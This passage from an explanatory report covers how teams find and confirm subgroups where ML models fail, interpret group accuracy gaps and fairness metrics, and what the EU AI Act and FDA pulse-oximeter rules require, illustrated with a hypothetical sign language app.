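Automatic descriptions can also be nonsense, such as "a photo of setup by banana". *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) avoids this by choosing the words first. A model that handles both images and text proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of pictures. It then tags every picture, and a program looks for combinations of tags where the tested model has low accuracy. As in the search for uncovered patterns, the program can drop any combination with too few cases (here,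 fewer than 10 pictures), along with all more specific combinations. The tags describe each slice the program finds. For example, one model tended to confuse polar bears with white teddy bears that were not holding anything.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a special type of model that first predicts named concepts and then works out its answer from those concepts. A sign language model of this type might predict the handshape, the position of the hand and its movement, then use these to choose a word. CB-SLICE analyses such a model in three steps:

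1. Change each predicted concept in turn to find the ones that most affect the answers the model got wrong.
2. Group the wrong answers by their scores on those concepts.
3. For each group, list the concepts that do most to determine which cases belong to it.

In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model had misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it answered 5 instead of 6. This explanation comes from the model's own intermediate predictions, whereas a caption written by a separate program may be unrelated to the cause. But somebody has to label the concepts and train a model that predicts them. If the app's own model works differently, the team would be studying a second model whose errors may not match the app's.

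### Precision at 10

Researchers usually compare these methods on data with known failing groups. Each method ranks the cases in a slice by how strongly they belong to it. For each known group, the researchers take the slice whose top ten cases include the most members of that group. Precision at 10 is the share of those ten cases that belong to the group, averaged over all the known groups. For example, if there are two known groups, and the top ten cases of their best slices include eight members of one and six of the other, the score is 0.7.

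Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with four other slice discovery methods and with K-means, a standard clustering method that ignores errors. They trained their concept-based models in two ways. These are the scores when they trained the concept stage before the answer stage.

| Known failing groups | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
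| Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Two unusual pairs of digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had the best score on three datasets and matched GEORGE on the cats and dogs dataset. When Konforti and colleagues trained both stages together, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

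The top ten cases can make a slice look more uniform than it is. On the bird pictures, 72% of the top ten cases in Domino's slices belonged to the known groups, but only 17% of all the cases in those slices did. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 78% and 70%.

Scores also depend on the set-up. Another research team's comparison gives Domino a perfect 1.00 on the same bird dataset. The scores may differ because Konforti and colleagues searched pictures from the training set, where few birds appear against the unusual background, so there were fewer examples of the failure to find.

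The known groups may not be the best description of the problem either. The model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. CB-SLICE found that errors about a bird's size also contributed. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized were water birds, and the model tended to misclassify land birds when it wrongly identified them as medium-sized. Precision at 10 does not count such a discovery, because it measures only how well a method finds groups that the researchers already knew about.

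### Single objects and written comments

A program that looks for bicycles may find four in a photograph and miss a fifth. If a slice discovery method marks the whole photograph as wrong, the cause is hard to see. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines each object separately. A language model suggests conditions that could cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and GH-ESD adds more from descriptions of the actual images. Another model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

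Conditions written as phrases can describe relationships that separate tags cannot. For example, "bicycle partly hidden by a person" includes what is hiding the bicycle, which the tags "bicycle" and "hidden" leave out. For the sign language app, a useful condition might be "one hand passes in front of the other".

To test the method, three researchers studied errors from real programs and defined 42 failing conditions, half for detecting objects and half for tracing their outlines. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these conditions. For detection, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also produced only 102 slices, compared with HiBug2's 3,666. According to a language model used as a judge, 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched a known failing condition, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

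The test was easier than real use because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined conditions with the correct answer, which removed the scattered errors that fit no pattern. In real data, a search can easily flag a chance cluster of such errors as a failing group.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which a person helps to find a slice. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to turn online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not into vectors. The program starts with a few comments that belong to a slice. It then picks a comment it cannot classify confidently, a person says whether it belongs, and the program updates its rule for recognising the slice.

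With the best selection strategies, the program reached competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available slice labels. For comments that had drawn the reaction "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easier to recognise than those based on readers' reactions, probably because their comments share more vocabulary. Accuracy can overstate how well a method works, because a program that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate if only 15% of comments belonged to the slice.

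The people who labelled the data had already defined these slices, so the experiment shows how easily a program can find more examples of a known pattern. A team could still use such a program to find many more examples of a problem, starting from a handful of complaints.

### Searching combinations of recorded characteristics

A team that has recorded people's characteristics can search them directly for failing groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows why the team should search combinations of characteristics. In the paper's toy example, half the population is Black and half is white, and half of each group are men. A program approves every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else.

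| Share approved | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The program looks perfectly fair when checked by race alone or by sex alone, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The British police face search had a milder version of the same problem.

Kearns and colleagues want a fairness test to cover every group in a large class, such as every combination of the recorded characteristics. A program passes if, for each of these groups,

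group's share of the population × difference between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

where γ is the largest violation the tester will accept. In the example, Black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the program fails if γ is 0.05. Multiplying by the group's share keeps tiny groups from dominating the result, but it also lets serious failures through. A group that makes up 1% of the population and has a rate 50 points from the average scores only 0.005. The sign language team would still need to test small groups such as left-handed signers over 80 separately.

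A computer can check the app's 1,344 patterns one by one, but with dozens of characteristics, or exact ages and incomes instead of bands, there are too many groups to list. In that case, an auditor can train a second model to predict from people's characteristics when the app will fail. If its predictions are better than chance, the cases it marks as likely failures form a group with a high error rate. Conversely, any large failing group provides a rule for predicting errors.

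Kearns and colleagues prove that checking all the groups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule fits perfectly. This is hard in the worst case even for simple rules such as "over 70 and left-handed", so there is probably no fast method that always finds a failing group when one exists. Standard learning methods often work well in practice, but a failing group may still exist even if an auditor using one finds nothing.

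The team must also limit which groups it searches. Any imperfect program is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong, but the team can't learn from that set how the program will treat the next user. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define. Given enough data, a pattern in such a group is likely to hold for new people too.

Kearns and colleagues tried the approach on data about 1,994 American communities, using a model that predicted which had high rates of violent crime. An auditing program searched for groups defined by a weighted sum of 18 characteristics, most of them related to race. Whenever it found a group with a very different false positive rate, the model was adjusted. This produced models that were fairer across the groups and still more accurate than always predicting low crime. However, the models were trained and evaluated on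 the same communities, so the experiment does not show that the improvement would hold for new ones. A weighted sum of 18 characteristics is also hard to turn into an instruction about whom to recruit.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A discovered slice helps a team only if someone can correctly say what is wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had some knowledge of machine learning. The model detects objects in everyday photographs, and the slices were made up of photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

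Each student saw 12 slices, with 20 pictures from each. Some slices came from Domino and some from a similar method, PlaneSpot. Others were random selections of the model's errors, for comparison. The students did not know which were which. For every slice, they described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on and marked the pictures that fitted their description.

This produced 180 hypotheses. The researchers looked for more pictures that matched each description, and found at least 15 pictures for 136 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general.

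| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the beliefs people formed from its slices were wrong.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the slice looked convincing. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods select pictures that the model gets wrong. In the sign language example, 50 of the 60 recordings in the slice might show long sleeves. But the data could contain another 400 recordings of people in long sleeves that the search left out because the app got nearly all of them right.

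People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. The sign language team should therefore ask several people, including at least one fluent signer, to describe each slice independently, and should test every plausible description.

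The study was small, and the students knew more about machine learning than about any particular use of the model. A fluent signer might recognise a pattern that the students would miss. The researchers also left out 44 hypotheses for lack of matching pictures. These may have concerned the rarest groups, which matter most for a test plan.

### Confirming a slice on fresh data

Even a correct description can refer to a pattern that arose by chance. Chen and colleagues counted a combination of tags as an error slice if it had at least 10 pictures and the model did at least 20 points worse on it than on average. In pictures of five bear species, they found 1,086 slices for one model. Suppose a model is right 78% of the time on every kind of picture. It would still get five or fewer right in about 5% of random groups of ten, so nearly 500 out of 10,000 such groups would qualify by chance. Many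 of HiBug2's slices were probably larger than ten pictures and more reliable, but the count alone does not show how many were real.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure called JANUS to separate real patterns from chance. It starts with a list of properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the data in two. In one half, it measures how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the property labels at random and measures again, which shows how large a gap chance can produce. If a property's gap stands out from the shuffled ones, it must also appear in the other half of the data, in the same direction and at a size of at least 10 points.

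One test used 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of how well language models handle long documents. The model got about half of them wrong. A slice search method called SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, but JANUS confirmed none of the 41 properties it tested. In a related analysis of half the data, the model's error rate seemed to be 36 percentage points lower when the text was dense with names, but the gap shrank to 5 points in the other half.

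The procedure did find strong patterns. In another test, the model had to look up codes in linked tables. It failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the difference.

Repantis and colleagues also ran JANUS 50,000 times on versions of the LongBench data with the errors shuffled, so that no real pattern remained. JANUS reported at least one false pattern in 23% of runs before the second check and in 8.5% after it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method did so less often, in 4.6% and 1.4% of runs. Most teams could therefore use this standard correction and set aside some data for confirmation.

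A strict check also misses real failures. In a simulation with the same number of cases as the LongBench test, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points only 3.8% of the time. The gap had to reach about 46 points for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming it. When a slice fails the second check in a small dataset, the team should call it unconfirmed, and should collect more cases if the failure could do serious harm.

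#### Confirming the sleeve problem

The team needs to settle the definition of the slice before it looks at the confirmation data. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) does this with a rule that assigns cases to a hidden slice. It fits the rule on one part of the data, freezes it, and evaluates it on an untouched part. The sign language team can do the same by writing down what counts as a covered wrist.

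The team should also split the data by signer rather than by recording. If recordings of the same woman appear in both halves, her habits could cause the errors that suggested the slice in one half and similar errors that seem to confirm it in the other.

The team can test the effect of sleeves with new recordings. Suppose it films 150 new signers, each making the same sign once with the wrists covered and once with the sleeves rolled up. The app gets 24 signs wrong with covered wrists (16%) and 9 wrong with uncovered wrists (6%). The gap has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 10, partly because the search had picked out recordings on which the app did unusually badly. But the remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and differences between signers cannot explain it.

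### Groups that the search cannot find

No method can discover a failing group that is absent from the data. If nobody in the 2,000 recordings has a tremor, there are no errors on signers with tremors to cluster. Adding more recordings of the same kinds of people does not help. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GH-ESD has this limit and that statistical analysis may also miss a failure when the data contain too few examples of it. HiBug2, for example, would discard a group with nine recordings even if the app got all nine wrong.

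HiBug2 can suggest groups that are not in the data. It takes a slice on which the model fails and replaces one tag with a similar one, or prompts a language model for other difficult combinations. Chen and colleagues found pictures that matched these suggestions, and in all three tasks they tried, the models did worse on those pictures than on average. For the app, a failure with loose sleeves might suggest testing gloves, bandages or large bracelets. These ideas, like those from Weaver or from users who try the app, need testing on new recordings.

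Some groups are in the data but are hard to detect from the images. An image vector may not distinguish people who learned to sign at 15 from those who signed as infants. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) addresses this problem in medical imaging by adding written reports and patient records to its search for errors. The sign language team could similarly include in its search details that it records but does not use as factors, such as the age at which each person learned to sign.

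### Adding a confirmed slice to the test plan

A confirmed slice needs a definition that another tester can apply without seeing the original cluster. A label like "Cluster 14" becomes useless once the team changes the model that produces the vectors. The new row for the app might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Factor | Sleeves |
| Levels | Wrist covered, wrist uncovered |
| How to assign a level | Covered if the sleeve hides the wrist for most of the sign; two people check |
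| Test data | 150 signers, each filmed both ways |
| Operating threshold | 0.8, as in the released app |
| Pass mark | At least 90% accuracy with covered wrists |
| Reason | Found by searching the errors, then confirmed with new signers |

Adding sleeves as a factor in the full design would double the number of combinations. The team can instead test them separately and combine them only with the factors most likely to make the problem worse, such as dim light. It should also check whom the problem affects most, since some people always cover their arms for religious reasons.

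The row should stay in the plan for later versions. Software developers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes regression testing for systems built on language models. Tests are grouped into slices, because a single wrong answer is weak evidence about such a system, and a release fails if performance on any one slice falls below a threshold.

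The team could use the previous version's score as the threshold, but a retrained app that is just as accurate as the old one will score slightly lower on a given slice almost half the time. The team should therefore decide in advance how large a drop to allow, and account for more false alarms as the number of slices grows.

The developers will probably try to fix the sleeve problem by adding recordings of covered wrists to the training data. If they add the test recordings, the app could do well on those 150 people and still fail on others, so the team has to keep those recordings out of the training data or film new signers.

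## What a difference between groups does and does not show

Suppose the sign language team fills the gap in its plan for signers over 70 and tests 1,000 signs from each age group. The app gets 95.5% right for younger signers and 89.5% for older ones, with enough people tested that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that these figures alone do not show that the app is unfair to older signers, and that equal figures alone would not have shown it to be fair.

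### Why the best possible model can score unequally

Pfohl and colleagues consider a model that gives the true probability of the outcome for every case, given the model's input. Poor training therefore can't explain any gap between groups. They then work out how the model would score under different assumptions about what causes what.

In these diagrams, → means "affects", and ↔ means that some unrecorded cause, such as working conditions, differs between groups. Pfohl and colleagues use ↔ because they do not treat group membership as a direct cause.

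| Diagram | What differs between groups | Example | Adjustment that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| group ↔ input → outcome | The mix of inputs | One group has more smokers, but smoking is equally risky for everyone | Compare people with the same inputs |
| input → outcome ↔ group | The outcome for the same input | Two patients have the same test results, but one breathes polluted air at work | Neither inputs nor outcomes are enough |
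| group ↔ outcome → input | How common each outcome is | Older signers use more medical words, but sign each word as others do | Compare cases with the same outcome |
| outcome → input ↔ group | How the same outcome looks | Users of Black ASL make a sign with two hands that others make with one | Neither inputs nor outcomes are enough |

For the app, the "outcome" is the word. It comes before the input because a person chooses a word and then signs it. The last column assumes that the model does not receive the person's group as an input.

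In all four cases, even the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others. More data and better training would not change that.

### A gap that comes from harder words

The sign language team now divides its results by type of word.

| | Everyday words | Medical words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger signers | 873 of 900 (97%) | 82 of 100 (82%) | 955 of 1,000 (95.5%) |
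| Signers over 70 | 485 of 500 (97%) | 410 of 500 (82%) | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) |

The app is equally accurate for both groups on each type of word. Its overall accuracy is lower for older signers because they use it more at the doctor's, and in this example many medical signs look alike.

To check this explanation, the team can calculate how younger signers would have scored with the older signers' mix of words: 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 82% = 89.5%. With this adjustment, the whole gap disappears. Pfohl and colleagues call this kind of comparison a controlled evaluation.

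If the app had read only 74% of older signers' medical words correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 85.5%, ten points below the younger signers' 95.5%. The mix of words would still explain six of those points, but the other four would need another explanation.

The choice of comparison group affects how large the unexplained difference looks. Pfohl and colleagues mainly compare each group with the whole population, adjusted to that group's mix. In this second case the adjusted population figure is 86.2%, which would seem to leave only 0.7 points to explain. The population figure is so low because older signers produced 500 of the 600 medical signs, so the team would mostly be comparing older signers with themselves. Comparing them with younger signers avoids this.

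An adjusted gap of zero does not rule out a problem with the app either. Medical signs may be hard for the app because they look alike, or because the developers collected few of them for training. The developers could fix the second problem, but the adjusted figures would be the same in both cases. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that a model can fit the data badly and still pass a controlled evaluation as easily as the best possible model.

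Another test of the method used US census data to compare racial and ethnic groups. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other whether a person had public health insurance. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. Adding each person's race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of public coverage depending on their race or ethnicity, though the data do not show why.

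### When the test data leave out the wrong people

These adjustments assume that the test data represent the people who will use the product. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, 200 of whom are ill, and a model correctly gives every patient a 20% risk. But the test data include only patients who had a scan to confirm the diagnosis. Everyone in group A had the scan. In group B, all the ill patients had it, but half of the healthy ones missed it because they felt better and could not take time off work.

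| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in the data | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Group B, in the data | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Group B, in reality | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If the model labels anyone below 50% as healthy, its accuracy in the data is 80% for group A and 67% for group B, but its true accuracy is 80% for both.

A conditional independence test, which checks whether the outcome still depends on the group among people with the same inputs, would not help. Here it would show a dependence, because 33% of group B's recorded patients are ill, compared with 20% of group A's. If developers responded by raising group B's risk scores, they would introduce errors into a correct model.

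Selection can also hide a real difference. If 300 of 900 patients in group B were ill but half of those 300 never had a scan, the data would contain 150 ill patients and 600 healthy ones. The illness rate would then be 20%, the same as for group A.

Pfohl and colleagues show that the damage depends on how people are selected into the data. If selection depends only on the inputs or only on the group, the best possible model for each group in the data is still right for everyone. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, as here, that model can be wrong for the people left out. The testers cannot tell from the recorded cases which situation applies, so they have to find out how people came to be included. The hospital could offer a scan to a random sample of those who missed theirs. The sign language team would have a similar problem if volunteers deleted their worst recordings before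 uploading.

### When wrong labels make the scores equal

The labels, which the testers treat as the correct answers, can be wrong more often for one group. Suppose the team tests the app on recordings from a trial, and the annotator who writes down each word does not know Black ASL and sometimes mistakes one of its signs for another word. The app makes the same mistake.

| | Black ASL | Other signers |
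|---|---|---|
| Signs tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| App agrees with the annotator | 940 | 940 |
| Both give the same wrong word | 100 | 0 |
| App is actually right | 840 | 940 |
| Reported accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| True accuracy | 84% | 94% |

The table of results would show no gap. If the app had instead read those 100 signs correctly, the same wrong labels would have made them count as errors, and the app would have looked worse than it was. Wrong labels can therefore hide a gap or create one, depending on whether the app repeats the annotator's mistakes. Someone fluent in Black ASL should relabel a random sample, without seeing the app's answers, to find out which happened.

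A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors, cited by Pfohl and colleagues, examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, a difference that testing the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed.

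Errors in assigning people to groups can also distort the measured difference. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that when software guesses each person's group, more reliable guesses make fairness estimates less biased and less variable. Suppose the app is 95% accurate for one group and 85% for another of equal size. If the team assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the measured accuracies are 93% and 87%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

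### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Even with perfect data, two testers can disagree about whether a model is fair. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 20% or 80%, its scores are exactly right, and doctors treat everyone with the higher score. Of the 1,000 patients in each group, 200 are high-risk in group A and 600 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
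| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Ill patients missed | 50% | 14% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 6% | 27% |

A tester who checks only the first two rows will find no difference between the groups, but the last two rows show that the model misses ill people far more often in group A and wrongly flags healthy people far more often in group B. Making the last two rows equal would mean giving some patients a score that does not match their risk, or using different thresholds for the two groups. Pfohl and colleagues note that when groups differ in how common an outcome is, a model that predicts well for each group will usually have unequal error rates.

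#### Weighing false matches against missed ones

Face recognition has a similar conflict, since a stricter threshold trades false matches for missed ones. Some metrics combine the two into one score. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed, can be written as

FDR = 1 − [α × largest gap in false matches + (1 − α) × largest gap in missed matches]

where 1 is perfectly fair and α sets how much false matches count. Applied to the British police test, it can favour either setting. Between ethnic groups, the largest gap in false matches was about 5.5 points at a threshold of 0.8 and zero at 0.9. The largest gap in missed matches was 11 points at 0.9. Assume it was one point at 0.8, where the software missed only 1% of people overall.

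| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Fairer setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.968 | 0.945 | 0.8 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.989 | 0.9 |

The verdict changes at an α of about 0.65. Calculation can't determine the right α, because it depends on how bad each error is and for whom. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect, whereas a missed match leaves the police roughly where they would be without the software. That is a good reason to give false matches more weight, though victims of unsolved crimes might disagree.

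The threshold also matters when comparing products. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) calculated the FDR of four face recognition systems at many thresholds. All four tended to be least fair at loose thresholds, where between one in a hundred and one in ten comparisons of different people produced a match.

Another choice is how to summarise differences across several groups. Suppose one system has false match rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 10% for four groups, and another has 1%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The gap between the best and worst group is nine percentage points for both. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, divides the average difference between pairs of groups by twice the average rate. It is 0.69 for the first system and 0.29 for the second, so the second looks much fairer, even though three of its groups have the 10% rate and only one does in the first.

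*ISO/IEC 19795-10*, the international standard for reporting differences between groups, calls for differences and ratios by group but does not prescribe a single fairness score, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The standard recommends using one threshold for everybody. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that choosing the most accurate threshold separately for each group makes a system look fairer than it is.

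#### Fime's comparison of 19 metrics

Fime, a company that tests biometric products, has studied this disagreement with academic partners. Its *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* describes a comparison of 19 metrics under varied real-world conditions and concludes that the right metric depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026) applies this to certification in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, concluding that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

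Fime's earlier work shows one way to test a metric. In *Identifying and addressing bias in biometric systems*, Di Manno and Sanon (2025) added bias of known strength to face recognition systems by altering one demographic characteristic in the samples step by step. They then checked how closely each metric followed the change. Metrics with a weight such as α were less stable. The researchers proposed a new metric without a weight, based on the difference between the rates of false and missed matches.

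This is a sensible test of whether a metric responds to bias, but it does not show that the metric measures what matters to the people affected. A formula without α still includes a judgement about which error is worse, but that judgement is now fixed.

For the sign language app, the team should choose its main metric before seeing the results. The team could count wrong words separately from requests to sign again, since a wrong word can do more harm. Publishing both counts would let readers who disagree with the chosen metric calculate a different one.

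### Why an explained gap still matters

The app makes 105 errors per 1,000 signs for older signers and 45 for younger ones. Even if medical words explain this gap, older signers still face more errors, and a doctor may misunderstand them as a result. The team needs to know the cause to choose a fix. If medical words are the problem, the team can record more of them or let users choose between two likely words. If the app reads older hands badly, the team needs more recordings of older signers. Equal scores are a poor target in themselves, because the team could reach them by making the app worse for younger people.

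One group can also face more errors than another even when the error rates are equal. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. False matches led staff to confront customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and an 11-year-old girl was among those searched. If a chain installs more cameras in one neighbourhood, residents there will face more false accusations even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Pfohl and colleagues also stress that fairness depends on what happens when people use a model, so accuracy alone cannot establish that a model is fair.

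According to FAS, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, had been linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. These cases cannot be used to estimate any group's error rate, but the harm is serious enough to justify investigating a difference between groups before anyone has explained it.

So the objections of Pfohl and colleagues are a reason to investigate further, even when the scores are equal, and not a good reason to ignore a gap.

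### What to record beside each score

Barocas and colleagues argue that documenting the choices behind an evaluation helps others interpret it. The team could publish these choices next to the 89.5% for signers over 70.

| Record | Example entry | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| People, signs and interval | Number of signers, 1,000 signs, 95% interval | Whether chance could explain the gap |
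| Mix of words and conditions | 50% medical words, against 10% for younger signers; share filmed in dim light | Whether this group had more hard cases |
| Adjusted score | Younger signers would score 89.5% with the same words | How much of the gap the mix explains |
| Training data | Number of older signers and of medical signs | Whether the developers could reduce the errors with more data |
| Selection | How the team recruited people, who dropped out, which recordings it discarded and why | Whether the data leave out people for whom the app fails |
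| Labels | Who labelled the signs, and how many labels a second fluent signer changed | Whether wrong labels hide or create a gap |
| Group membership | Signers gave their own age | Whether people are in the right group |
| Threshold and errors | 0.8; counts of right words, wrong words and requests to repeat | Whether another metric would change the verdict |

The team needs the same details for younger signers. Finding that 4% of labels for older signers were wrong means little if nobody checked the labels for younger ones. If the team does not know something, such as why volunteers dropped out, it should write "unknown" rather than omit the row, so that readers can see which explanations remain possible.

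## What laws and standards require test plans to cover

The sign language team could publish a full record for every group it tested, but probably no law specifies which groups it must test. The app is not a medical device or a hiring tool, and the European Union does not classify helping people talk to each other as a high-risk use. Only a few kinds of product have rules on testing by group, and those rules differ widely. The table compares three of them.

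| | EU AI Act | FDA draft on pulse oximeters | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | High-risk AI systems | Devices that estimate blood oxygen | Software that screens people for jobs or promotion |
| Status in late 2026 | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Draft, not binding | In force |
| Groups | The people the system is meant for, with no list | Three skin tone groups, both sexes | Sex, and race or ethnicity |
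| Intersections | No mention | Quotas for each sex within each skin tone group | Sex combined with race or ethnicity |
| Input conditions | Those of the intended setting | Low oxygen, movement, weak blood flow | None |
| Number of cases | "Sufficiently representative" | At least 150 people | No minimum |
| Very small groups | No rule | Quotas set a minimum size | Auditor may leave out any below 2% of the data |

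### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its main testing duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. A face search like the one British police use would probably count as high-risk in an EU country.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect the places and contexts in which people will use it and how they behave there, so the requirement covers input conditions as well as groups. If the sign language app were high-risk, its makers would struggle to justify test data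 with no fast signing.

The same article requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to look for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must also identify gaps in the data that prevent it from complying with the Act, and work out how to fill them. This comes close to requiring a coverage check, but the Act does not specify a method, so a provider could search for every uncovered combination or only check a list of age bands.

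Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Robustness includes coping with errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Other parts of the Act call for accuracy figures for specific groups in the technical documentation and, where appropriate, in the instructions. Providers need some disaggregated evaluation to produce these figures, but the Act sets no pass mark or maximum gap between groups.

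It also does not specify how many people are enough. A provider with three older signers in dim light could call its data sufficiently representative, and an inspector who disagreed would have no figure to cite. European standards bodies were supposed to supply such details, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, cites this delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

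| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems on the market before the new dates will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and continue for years without meeting Article 10, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

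#### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including the data on ethnic origin that a team needs to compare results by ethnicity. These categories also include health and religion, but not age or sex. Volunteers can give explicit consent, but a company that wants to check how its product treats existing customers may not be able to ask them all.

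The amendment adds an Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. The provider must meet all these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
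- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data.

The original Act already gave providers of high-risk systems a similar permission. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems, if the possible bias could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amendment explicitly creates no duty for these additional parties to look for bias.

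The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the campaign group EDRi lists protections for special category data among those that the amendment "weakens or complicates". According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities commented on the proposal in January 2026 that processing such data should remain strictly necessary, within clear limits and with strong safeguards. The final text contains the words "strictly necessary" and the conditions above. More organisations may now hold sensitive data, which is a real drawback. But without permission to process it, many of them could not find out whether their product fails an ethnic minority, a problem that product teams have described in interviews.

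The ban on sharing could also restrict outside audits, because an outside auditor is arguably another party. A company may therefore have to run the tests itself and give the auditor only the totals.

### The FDA's rules for pulse oximeters

In its plan for testing pulse oximeters, the FDA answers the four questions about groups, conditions, numbers and small groups more precisely than any of the AI rules do, though most oximeters are not AI products. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through the finger. Some oximeters can read too high on darker skin, so a doctor may miss dangerously low oxygen.

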